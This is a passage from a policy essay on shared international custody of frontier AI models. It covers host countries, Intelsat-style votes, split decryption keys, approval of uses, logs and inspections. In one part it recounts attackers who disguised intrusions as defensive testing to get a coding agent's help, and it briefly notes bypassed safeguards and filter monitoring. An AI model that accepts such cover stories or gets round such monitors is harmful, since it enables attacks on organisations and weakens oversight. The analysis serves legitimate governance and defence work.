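Ukraine hit AI infrastructure more directly. In October its drones struck three of the six Russian data centers of the technology company Yandex and shut two down completely. One of the three reportedly housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). The strikes derailed AI research, according to ABC News (2026, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*). Repairs will reportedly take months, and the disruption spread to other countries where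 Yandex operates (RFE/RL, *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*). Drones also hit data centers of the bank Sber and the internet company VK. Russia had earlier attacked data centers in Ukraine, according to Meduza.

None of these attacks was a seizure, and nothing suggests the attackers obtained any data. An outside power that feared a shared model could likewise destroy the machines running it without the key. Members could reduce this risk by keeping encrypted backups far apart, in countries unlikely to be in the same war. The Bahrain losses suggest that several buildings in one small country should count as a single site.

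### Neutral hosts

Some of these problems might be easier to manage in a country that has little interest in the model. The usual legal tool is a headquarters agreement, a treaty in which a host country gives special protection to an international organization's premises, property and staff. Under the United Nations' 1947 agreement with the United States, American officials can't enter its New York headquarters on official business without the Secretary-General's consent. If the electricity supply fails, the authorities must treat the United Nations' needs as equal to those of essential government agencies, though an AI data center would need a much stronger version of that clause.

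Such treaties work well when the host values its reputation, but they can't stop a host that is willing to break them. Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran's government backed them. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages the following May, but they were held until January 1981. A host that seized a model could finish copying it before a court received the first complaint.

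A host state can also interfere without entering the data center. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. A cluster of AI chips can't be moved temporarily to another city as that debate was.

Estonia has applied similar protection to computers. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps backups of important state databases in a data center there, often called a "data embassy". Estonia controls the equipment, and Luxembourg's officials need permission to enter the protected area. The backups are meant to let Estonia keep the state running if an attack or occupation destroys its systems at home.

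Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is the closest existing precedent for a custody site, but its host has had little reason to interfere with it. The two countries are allies in the European Union and NATO, and Luxembourg has no obvious use for Estonia's land register. A frontier model would give a host state and its allies much more reason to break in.

Saudi Arabia wants to offer data embassies commercially. In *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*, Tayara, a business consultant, describes a draft Global AI Hub Law that would give designated data centers sovereign status through agreements with foreign states and companies. Tayara believes the law could become a model for other countries, and also praises the state-backed company Humain for keeping AI under Saudi control. A foreign member would want firm guarantees that its own site was exempt from such control.

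Saudi Arabia has land, cheap energy and money. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that AWS and Humain will provide up to 50 megawatts for AI by 2028. That is far less than the gigawatt scale Brookings describes for large AI data centers, but it could be enough to run a model for a limited group of users. An American operator would also give Washington its own claim to the site. However, the site would be in the same region as those Iran bombed. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates have considered putting data centers underground. Brookings warns that hardening is costly and may not withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply.

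Switzerland is a more natural candidate. It already hosts CERN and the United Nations' European headquarters, and companies run data centers in some of its old military bunkers. But its neutrality has not always kept foreign intelligence services out. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that supplied encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and had it sell machines whose codes they could break. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993. Members of a custody agreement would therefore want their own inspectors to check the hardware, wherever it was.

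Switzerland also has to buy its AI chips from abroad. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have capped Swiss purchases of the most advanced chips, then withdrew it in May. Other hosts have similar reasons to pay attention to American policy. Malaysia's investment authority told data center operators in November to shut out seven organizations that Washington considers security risks, according to Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026). Malaysia has become a major location for data centers. A neutral host might face similar pressure to cut off a member of the group.

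Some candidate host countries have too little electricity for the largest data centers. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, more than Luxembourg's total consumption and about 15% of Switzerland's.

| Host | Law | Power for a one-gigawatt site | Military protection | Exposure to larger states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Good; has hosted a data embassy under treaty | Very poor | Tiny army, but a member of NATO | High; depends on its neighbours and allies |
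| Switzerland | Good; long experience with international organizations | Difficult | Own army and bunkers, but no ally has promised to defend it | Moderate; imports chips and has tolerated foreign spying |
| Saudi Arabia | Uncertain; the data embassy law was a draft | Good | Large forces, but within range of Iranian missiles and drones | High; relies on American chips and arms |
| Singapore, which MAGIC's proposers mention | Good courts, but no comparable data embassy | Difficult; little land or domestic energy | Strong for its size, but very small territory | High; depends on trade with both the United States and China |

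No country does well on all four counts, but the members don't have to put everything in one place. An encrypted copy of a trillion-weight model fits on a few disks and uses almost no power in storage. Luxembourg or Switzerland could keep such a backup, along with a key share in a separate vault, under an agreement like Estonia's. Anyone who raided the backup would get only an encrypted file. The running model could go where there is enough electricity, preferably in at least two countries unlikely to act together.

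## Ownership shares, votes and vetoes

A member with enough votes can often get what it wants without breaking the agreement, whereas a host state would have to break it to seize a model. Of the joint-ownership plans, only Intelsat for AGI has voting rules detailed enough to work through. The equity figures below come from Forethought's text, and the vote counts are calculated from them.

### Who can carry a vote

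The plan divides the organization's equity as follows:

- the United States: 52%
- the other eight founders: 15% between them
- countries in good standing, which have not trained very large models without permission: 10%
- later buyers, which can be countries, companies or individuals: 23%

Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals have no votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The United States can therefore pass or block any of them alone, since everyone else together has 48%.

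Major decisions are harder to pass, but the proposal contains two versions of the rule. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty at the end requires only two-thirds of the votes.

Under the summary's rule, the United States needs the support of at least five of the eight other founders, so any four of them can block it. Under the draft treaty, blocking it takes more than a third of the votes, and the eight together hold only 15%. Even if all eight objected, the United States could still win with 14.7 of the 33 percentage points held by later buyers and countries in good standing.

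The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes:

- choosing the company that develops the AI
- limiting what goes into the AI's "constitution", the document that describes how it should behave
- deploying a model or releasing its weights
- passing the intellectual property to a private company
- amending the treaty and enforcing the organization's agreements.

Because enforcement needs two-thirds of the votes, the United States can block any action against itself. The list also leaves out important questions, such as whether to approve a member's training run above the 10^27 FLOP limit or to change that limit. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could approve its own companies' training runs and refuse everyone else's.

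MacAskill may have meant the list only as examples. But the draft doesn't specify who decides whether a question is major. If members settle that by an ordinary vote, the United States can decide when it needs its allies' consent.

### Shares that carry no vote

Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and the organization recalculated each country's share of the remaining votes. The United States would then have:

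52 / (100 − 23) = 52 / 77 = 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds, so under the draft treaty the United States could pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. The other eight founders would have 19.5%. The United States could still do this if companies bought only 22 points of the available equity.

The same thing could happen at the start. Until someone buys the 23%, the United States has 52 of the 77 percentage points that have owners. During this period, the founders would probably choose the developer and set the first limits on the AI's behaviour.

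It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a board seat, and these countries would receive their equity without investing. If their shares don't count, the American share of the vote would be 58% if other countries buy the whole 23%, and 78% if companies do.

The organization could avoid this by measuring two-thirds against all equity, including non-voting shares. The summary's rule is a stronger protection because the number of founders doesn't change when someone sells shares.

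### Votes and keys

Equity makes no difference to the encryption keys, since any six of the nine founders can decrypt the weights.

| Action | Can the United States do it alone? | Can the other eight founders stop the United States? | Can others do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an ordinary decision | Yes | No | No |
| Pass a major decision under the summary | No | Yes, any four can | No |
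| Pass a major decision under the draft treaty, with all equity voting | No | Only with other countries' help | No |
| Pass a major decision under the draft treaty, with companies owning the full 23% | Yes | No | No |
| Decrypt the weights | No | Yes, any four can | Yes, any six can |

Six founders could therefore unlock the model against American wishes. If the eight have equal shares, those six would have about 11% of the votes. They would be breaking the rules, but they could run the model on the half of the project's chips that are outside the United States.

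The keys also give the smaller founders more power than their votes do. Any four of them can refuse to unlock the model, even after the United States has won the vote to deploy it. If the keyholders must keep renewing their consent, as in the six-hour lease described earlier, those four could also stop a running model over an ordinary decision they disliked, such as a budget.

This is partly intentional, since MacAskill wants the keys to protect against an American takeover. But letting six founders act without the United States does not serve that purpose, and the US government would probably object to it.

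### Giving one keyholder more weight

Allocating the keys in proportion to equity would defeat their purpose, because the United States could then decrypt the weights alone. The nine founders hold 67 points between them, so a two-thirds threshold would be about 45, and the United States holds 52.

The group could also make the United States a mandatory keyholder. In the earlier example with the key 11, it could break the key into 4 and 7, which add up to 11. The United States would get the 4, and the other eight members would split the 7 so that any five of them could recover it. Unlocking the model would then require the United States and five others.

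Weighted shares can produce the same result. If the United States has four shares, each of the other eight founders has one, and the quorum is nine of the twelve shares, the others can't reach it without the United States. If the United States has three shares and the quorum is eight of eleven, it still needs five others, but the other eight can act without it.

The last column uses the same illustrative assumption as before, that each founder has an independent 10% chance of refusing:

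| Key rule | Who can unlock without the United States | Who can refuse | Chance that the model is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share each, 6 of 9 | Any six others | Any four founders | 0.8% |
| Three American shares, 8 of 11 | All eight others together | The United States and one other, or any four others | 6.1% |
| Four American shares, 9 of 12 | Nobody | The United States alone, or any four others | 10.5% |

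A mandatory keyholder makes use of the model much easier to block and hardly any safer from theft. If each founder also has a 10% chance of losing its shares to a thief, the chance of a leak falls only from 0.006% to 0.004%. The mandatory keyholder is also a single point of failure, because nobody could recover the model if the United States lost or destroyed its part of the key. The middle option looks like the best compromise. It stops a small group of allies from acting without Washington, but doesn't let Washington block everyone else indefinitely.

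### How the real Intelsat shared votes

The original Intelsat began with a larger American share than MacAskill proposes. According to *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025), the US government first expected to make separate deals with individual countries. The Europeans instead negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organization. Apart from their unity, they had little to bargain with. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) explains that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realized their technology wasn't good enough.

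The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the founding terms of August 1964. The United States received 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% in total, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61% × 0.83 = 50.6%.

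For fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets and large contracts, the winning side needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member had. In practice, this meant the United States plus 12.5 points from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan, which Washington had brought in as a counterweight to Europe, had only 8.5 points between them, so the European countries, which had the other 30.5, could block a decision by voting together.

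They couldn't always block it for long. If the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some decisions about the first satellites fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan.

This rule has an advantage over a fixed two-thirds threshold because the United States needed 12.5 points from other members, or 8.5 for some decisions after 60 days, however large its own share was. MacAskill's plan starts with a similar requirement of 14.7 points, but under the draft treaty that requirement could fall to zero as companies bought shares.

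The United States also had influence that didn't depend on votes. Comsat, the American company that cast the country's votes, managed the satellite system for all the members. Pelton, who worked there, recalls that a Comsat vice president chaired the committee that made the main decisions. Comsat had also started arranging the first satellite with an American manufacturer before the members signed the agreement. In Intelsat for AGI, the company that develops the model could have similar influence because it would know the most about the model.

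In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Talks began in February 1969, and according to a tenth-anniversary history by COMSAT, the new rules took effect in February 1973, after 54 of the 80 member governments had approved them. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) made three important changes:

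1. Each member's share would depend on how much it used the system.
2. No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. The others would divide any excess equally.
3. A substantive decision needed either four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all the board members except three, regardless of their votes.

The third change ended the United States' power to veto decisions alone. A decision could pass over American objections if all but three board members supported it. On the 20-member board, that meant 17 votes, so the United States needed three allies to block a decision. On a board of nine, the same rule would require six votes, the number MacAskill requires to decrypt the weights.

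The American share kept falling as other countries used the system more. By July 1996 it was 19%, still the largest of any member's, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The share could also rise, and Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports an annual increase of about two points. MacAskill's plan does not adjust shares for use, so the United States would keep its 52% even if other countries came to use the model far more.

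Hadshar thinks the United States accepted the bargain partly because it cared most about the early decisions, particularly which type of satellite to use, and expected its technological lead to shrink anyway. A country that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise a renegotiation.

In July 2001 Intelsat, which by then had 148 member countries, transferred its satellites to a private company. The GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) describes growing competition from other satellite companies and undersea cables, and complaints that decisions among governments were too slow. In 2004 the new company's board approved a sale to four private investors, which would end ownership by the telephone companies and agencies that had represented the members.

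States that shared an AI model could lose control of it in the same way. MacAskill's draft treaty classes passing the intellectual property to a company as a major decision, so the United States could do it alone if it held at least two-thirds of the votes.

Intelsat shows that allies will accept unequal votes and can later renegotiate them. It is weaker evidence about how such rules work in a serious dispute, because most decisions under the first agreement were unanimous, according to Hadshar. Members also had less at stake than they would with a frontier model.

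### NATO's Multilateral Force

In the early 1960s, the United States and its allies tried to design the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO countries would own and crew together. A newspaper report from early 1963, *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals*, describes about 200 Polaris missiles on 25 or more ships. The crews would wear a common uniform, and European members would pay more than half the cost. Any participant could veto an order to fire.

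These equal vetoes wouldn't have given the members equal power. Each ally could have stopped the shared missiles from being used, but the United States had many more missiles of its own and could fire those without asking anyone. A veto over a shared AI model would likewise do little to restrain a member that had another model just as capable.

France rejected the idea almost immediately, when President de Gaulle turned it down at a press conference in January 1963 (Kustnetsov, *The Multilateral Force debates*). Britain was still uncommitted in June 1964, when the defence secretary told Parliament that a working group in Paris had not decided who would control firing. He assumed there would be an American veto (Hansard, 1964).

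The veto was still in dispute that December, when British and American ministers met at the White House. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told his West German counterpart that the United States would not give up its veto. But George Ball, the under secretary of state, didn't want to rule out ever giving it up, because a politically united Europe might one day justify a new arrangement. The British feared this would encourage some Germans to hope for a European force free of American control.

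Ball pointed out that Britain would have a veto too. The British foreign secretary, Patrick Gordon Walker, replied that there was a point beyond which one country couldn't hold out against all the others. This is a good reason to doubt that a small state could always use its veto. New Zealand would have the same power as Japan to withhold its part of an AI model's key, but it might find that power much harder to use.

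They also disagreed about what made members equal. Ball wanted everyone to join the mixed crews, so that West Germany would have the same standing as the other Europeans. Gordon Walker argued that "control rather than manning was the measure of equality". Britain proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, and estimated that British submarines and bombers would provide a third of its power.

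Gordon Walker's distinction seems right for an AI project. Putting Dutch and Japanese engineers in the data center would help their governments understand the model and notice violations, but it wouldn't give them a say in how the organization used it.

The allies never built the fleet. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *multilateral force* attributes the plan's failure to disagreements over basing and financing, so the veto was probably only one of several causes. Mixed crews were less of a problem, since the US Navy ran a destroyer with one for about a year and a half. This suggests that operating shared equipment may be easier than agreeing on who can order its use.

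### Deadlock and emergencies

When members can't agree, the outcome depends on the default. A missile stays in its tube unless enough people agree to fire it. An AI model that needs regular renewals from the keyholders stops when they disagree, while one they have unlocked indefinitely keeps running. The same four founders could therefore shut the model down under the first system but be unable to stop it under the second.

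The draft treaty makes deploying a model a major decision but doesn't mention withdrawing one. If withdrawal is an ordinary decision, the United States alone could withdraw a model from everyone, much as it did with Fable 5. It could also keep a dangerous model running unless enough keyholders could stop it.

An AI treaty would need to specify, for each kind of decision, what happens when a proposal fails to win the required majority. Delegations negotiating Intelsat's permanent rules disagreed about this. According to an American official's letter published by the US State Department, some thought that rejecting a proposal required its own two-thirds vote in the members' assembly, while the United States and others thought that a proposal was automatically rejected if it failed to win two-thirds.

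Under Intelsat's rules, the chair of the board decided whether a question was substantive or procedural. Two-thirds of the board members voting, each with one vote, could overrule the chair. A similar rule would stop the United States from using its majority to declare a major decision ordinary.

The 60-day rule in the first Intelsat agreement could also be useful, for example in a deadlock over a budget. But it resolved deadlocks in favour of the largest member, and 60 days is far too long when a model is behaving dangerously. Lowering the quorum in an emergency would be faster, but it would give a member that wanted control a reason to declare an emergency.

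Members could reduce that risk by making it easier to stop a model than to start it. For example, any three founders could pause the model for 24 hours, but extending the pause would take five and unlocking the weights again would take the usual six. Members would also need to limit repeated pauses, or three founders could keep the model offline by pausing it again every day. Easier pauses wouldn't help a member that urgently needed to use the model, perhaps to defend itself against a cyberattack. The founders could approve some defensive uses in advance, but would have to describe them narrowly.

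Members could also fail to agree on new rules. Intelsat's first agreement aimed to have permanent terms in force by January 1970, but its original terms applied until they were replaced. The new terms took effect three years late, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime. Hadshar notes that American negotiators had wanted the first agreement to last as long as possible.

MacAskill's draft sets a deadline for permanent arrangements but doesn't specify what happens if members miss it. If the existing terms continue, the United States can keep its 52% by refusing to agree to anything else. If they expire, nine governments will each have part of the key to an extremely capable model, with no agreed rules for using it.

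## Deciding who may use the model and for what

Once enough keyholders have unlocked a model, it will answer anyone who can reach it, so the members also need rules about who may use it. They can't vote on every request. If the model got 100 million requests a day, and an official from each of six member states spent one minute approving each request, the members would need 1.25 million officials working eight-hour shifts.

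Members could automate the votes. Each would run its own filter, and the system would release an answer only if six of the nine filters passed it. But all nine governments could then read every prompt. The filters would also only be applying rules that people had written beforehand, so in practice the members would be deciding about kinds of use.

### Four levels of approval

The broadest decision is whether to release a model at all. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually base this decision on independent tests, and could ask the developer for more tests, safeguards or training before agreeing. In a custody arrangement, the keyholders could do the same before contributing their shares.

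Members would then approve classes of use. OpenAI already sorts cybersecurity uses into classes for GPT-5.5. Everyone can use the ordinary version to review code and fix flaws. Verified defenders get more precise safeguards for work such as analysing malware. A third version, for authorised attacks that test a system's defences, comes with stronger identity checks and account controls. Members could vote on descriptions like these and leave joint staff to match applicants to them. AI research would need its own class, since it could help one member build a successor model.

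Some projects, such as research on how a virus evades a vaccine, are too dangerous to approve under a general rule. A small committee from several member states could review these one at a time. Inspectors would check the records afterwards, because even someone who applied honestly could later misuse the model.

| Decision | Who would make it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | A quorum of member governments | A few times a year |
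| Allow a class of uses | A quorum sets the rules, and joint staff apply them | Rules every few months; applications daily |
| Allow one high-risk project | A committee of experts from several members | Perhaps dozens of times a year |
| Audit past use | Inspectors from several members | Continuously, by sampling |

### Smallpox research at two laboratories

The World Health Organization (WHO) has reviewed high-risk smallpox research project by project since 1999. It declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories still have its authorisation to keep the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and a Russian institute in Siberia known as Vector. Researchers who want to experiment with the live virus submit a proposal to an advisory committee, which considers whether the work is essential for public health. The committee meets about once a year and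 reports to the assembly of WHO's member states. WHO teams also inspect both laboratories.

This system has allowed useful research, including tests of the drug tecovirimat against live smallpox virus. In 2018, tecovirimat became the first smallpox treatment that American regulators approved. But a hospital facing a cyberattack could not wait for an annual meeting, so an AI committee would need to be able to meet within hours.

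WHO also has no physical control over the virus. The United States and Russia keep it in their freezers, and either could start an experiment without telling the committee. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, has said that the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s, when a Moscow laboratory was one of the authorised holders. The committee did not exist then, but a committee that only reviews proposals could not have stopped such a programme.

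Split keys would give an AI committee more power than WHO has, because a project could not start without the keyholders' cooperation. The committee would lose that advantage if a member had its own readable copy of the model. Forgotten copies are also a risk. In 2014, American government scientists found old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room in Maryland, far from either authorised laboratory.

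### One request, from application to log

Suppose New Zealand's electricity grid operator wants to find security flaws in the software that controls its substations. The timings below are illustrative, but several of the steps follow what AI companies already do.

1. On day 1, the operator applies to New Zealand's national office. It identifies itself, describes the work and attests that it has the required security controls. Anthropic asks applicants to its Cyber Verification Program for the same information.
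2. By day 3, the national office has confirmed that the operator controls the software. It signs the application, so the other members know which government vouched for it.
3. By day 5, joint staff have approved the search for flaws and the drafting of patches, which both fall within an existing class. The operator also wants a working attack, to see whether one of the flaws could cut off the power. Staff send that part to the project committee.
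4. On day 6, three named engineers receive credentials that cover one body of code for 30 days. The credentials also limit how much output they can collect, because someone with enough of it could train a rival model.
5. The engineers submit the code. Filters check the request and the answer as the model writes it. If a filter raises an alarm, the system pauses while a larger model reviews the conversation, a method described in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).
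6. The engineers receive a list of suggested patches and review each one before installing it.
7. The system records who made the request, what they asked, what they received and how much chip time it took. It encrypts this record and sends a digital fingerprint of it to all nine members, so that nobody can change it later without the others noticing.

The engineers never talk to the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access and can try to steer the model. A tool that returns only patches gives users no way to ask for an attack. This works best when applicants scan their own software. A patch for a widely used program also shows where the flaw is, and an attacker could exploit it on machines that don't have the patch yet.

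The filters will also make mistakes. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Members would have to agree on how many legitimate users they were willing to frustrate, and a country with many security companies might prefer looser filters than its partners would.

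### Who can read the log

The log would include weaknesses in New Zealand's power grid, some of them not yet fixed, so it would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. But without a log, inspectors would have almost nothing to check.

Anthropic requires customers who use Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days. It said when introducing the same rule for Fable 5 that the policy had real downsides with customers but let it investigate ways around the safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring would run on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

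Custody members could combine that approach with a split key. New Zealand would store the encrypted log, and any five of the other eight members could together open a single entry if they gave a reason. New Zealand couldn't block an investigation of itself, and no single partner could browse its records. New Zealand would also need to keep copies outside its territory, because otherwise it could delete an incriminating entry and claim that a disk had failed.

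Inspectors might not need to read most entries. Bluemke and colleagues describe tools that would let an auditor run an agreed test on private data, learn only the result and verify that the test ran correctly. In 2023 they found that the field still lacked general-purpose software for this. An automated search for known attack patterns seems achievable sooner than one that can recognise political repression.

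### Joint data centers or licensed copies

One option in Belfield's plan is for the members to send the model's weights to a licensed body in each country. New Zealand's request would go differently if they had done that.

If New Zealand ran a licensed copy of the model, its grid operator's code would stay in the country. If the code went to a joint data center instead, the host state might be able to read it, depending on how well the trusted hardware works. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, apply to frontier AI an earlier theory that states at the hub of a network can cut others off or watch the traffic that passes through. A licensed copy protects a member from both, but makes it harder for partners to see what that member is doing.

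A local copy could save several days of paperwork, because a national body could approve the operator the same afternoon. It could also keep working if a foreign government objected or an undersea cable broke. It would save little time on the network, since a signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel from Auckland to California and back, which is trivial for a job that takes hours.

The strongest argument against licensed copies is still the risk of theft, which rises with each additional copy. Copies are also difficult to take back. The operators of a joint data center can cancel an abusive user's credentials within minutes, but to withdraw a national copy, the other countries must persuade a government to delete it and then trust that it has.

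The best compromise is probably to serve the strongest model from joint data centers and give national bodies copies of an older one. The older model would keep essential services running during a dispute. Its theft would still be serious, but less so once open-weight models had similar abilities.

### Misusing lawful access

A government could use approved access against its own population. Its interior ministry might apply to use the model for translation and document search, then use it to search intercepted messages for people who criticise the president. Each request would look much like ordinary office work, and a filter designed to detect cyberattacks or biological weapons would let it through.

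Approvals should therefore specify the user and the source of the data as well as the task. For example, a health ministry could search medical research under a general approval, while police who wanted to search private messages would need approval for that project. Inspectors could then check the log for unusual volumes of text or repeated names, but they couldn't tell from the log whether the people named were suspected terrorists or journalists. For that, they would need to see the warrants. Many governments would refuse to share them, and allies that benefit from the surveillance might prefer not to ask.

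A member could also attack its partners under cover of defensive work. Woodward and Rogoyski recount a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers passed their work off to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive testing and used it for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. They broke into only a few. A member's intelligence service would have a more convincing cover story, because its defensive project might be genuine.

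Several checks could expose this kind of misuse:

- Before each scan, the system could ask the user to prove control of the target by placing a random code on it.
- Reviewers could look at all of an account's activity together. OpenAI does this when its filters flag a user, because an attack divided into small tasks may look harmless in any one conversation.
- A partner that detected an intrusion could ask for a search of the logs for its own network addresses at the time of the attack.
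- Inspectors could compare the log with how much the chips had been running. Belfield describes sending challenges to random chips to detect secret training runs. A chip that answers late may be busy with unreported work, and the inspectors learn nothing about the content.

The chip check matters most for licensed copies, because a national body could run the model without logging anything. But it covers only chips that inspectors know about. A member that had extracted the weights could run them on other machines, and these checks probably wouldn't reveal it.

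### Rationing in 2026

Companies and the US government both restricted access to the most capable models in 2026, but they used different criteria. In April, Anthropic released Mythos only to selected organizations that secure critical software. The company explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a wider release. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that the programme then grew from roughly 50 organizations to about 200, in more than 15 countries. The countries reportedly included India, Japan and Switzerland as well as the Five Eyes allies.

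This gave a private company a lot of influence over other countries' defences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies were helping to decide which defenders got the best tools. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without authorization on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

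The government's order of 12 June based access on nationality instead. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated a foreigner's remote use of the model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that remote access to software generally wasn't one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

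On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access. Foreign partners that had joined the programme only weeks earlier had to wait while Anthropic continued talks with the government.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the first request of this kind before a launch. OpenAI complied, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI says it told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved each customer and that access was limited to around 20 partners.

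The companies' verification programmes now have an application process and some published requirements. In June the government had neither, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that it initially made no exception for allies. But a company can turn down a foreign hospital without answering to that hospital's government. Shared custody could improve on both by publishing its criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal to a panel from several member states.

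### Terms for countries outside

Most countries would not be founders of Intelsat for AGI, and many might never buy a stake. Forethought's draft treaty would treat a non-member as being in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission and had not attacked a member, including by cyberattack. In return, it would receive:

- the right to buy access to models that the organization had chosen to offer, and to trade in products developed with AI
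- a fraction of the profits
- a promise that AI would not be used to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil
- a "fair share" of resources that AI makes newly valuable.

The profits could be substantial for large countries. Half of the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally, and the other half in proportion to population. If all 184 United Nations members other than the founders qualified, India would have about 1% of the equity and Estonia about 0.03%. Out of $100 billion in profit, India would get roughly $1 billion and Estonia roughly $28 million.

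The other terms are weaker. The organization could offer non-members only an old model and still keep its promise of access. Its members would also decide who was in good standing, and the United States might eventually be able to decide this alone, as it might the draft treaty's other major decisions. The promise about sovereignty includes no way for non-members to check that it is kept. Giving them the right to request a search of the logs after a suspected attack would make it more credible.

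A promised share of a plant's output can be worth little when another state controls the plant, as Iran's stake in Eurodif shows. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden set up Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium in southern France. Sweden withdrew, and in 1975 Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake. Iran also lent $1 billion for the plant and gained the right to buy 10% of its output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. When Iran later wanted the enriched uranium, France refused to supply it. The two countries settled in 1991, after France had agreed to repay about $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

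Iran had stopped its own payments, so this isn't simply a case of a reliable partner losing its rights. Many governments were also glad that Iran didn't get the uranium. French control of the plant limited proliferation but left Iran without a secure supply.

In one respect, a country that depended on Intelsat for AGI would be more exposed to a cutoff than a reactor operator, which can stockpile years' worth of fuel. The country could keep the patches and medical discoveries it had already received, but it would lose the model's help with new problems, such as the next cyberattack, as soon as the organization cancelled its credentials.

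## Extending custody to the training of successor models

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and by November Fable 5.2 had replaced it at the top of the rankings. If Fable 5 had been in shared custody, the members would have spent most of that time guarding a model that would soon be outranked. An agreement that covers only a finished model also leaves each member free to train the next one alone.

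### How quickly a locked model falls behind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon of any public model at about 27 hours, on tasks that mostly involve software. They find that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the leading model's horizon would be:

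27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 27 × 10 = 270 hours

That is nearly seven working weeks, while a model locked at the start of the year would still manage just over three days.

The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which would mean that horizons become between 8 and 13 times longer each year. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Custody depends mostly on the rate, because the rate determines how fast the gap opens.

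A locked model keeps its abilities, so a hospital could go on using it to search medical research for years. But it would quickly lose value for security work, because the grid operator in the earlier example would be patching its software against attackers who might have newer models.

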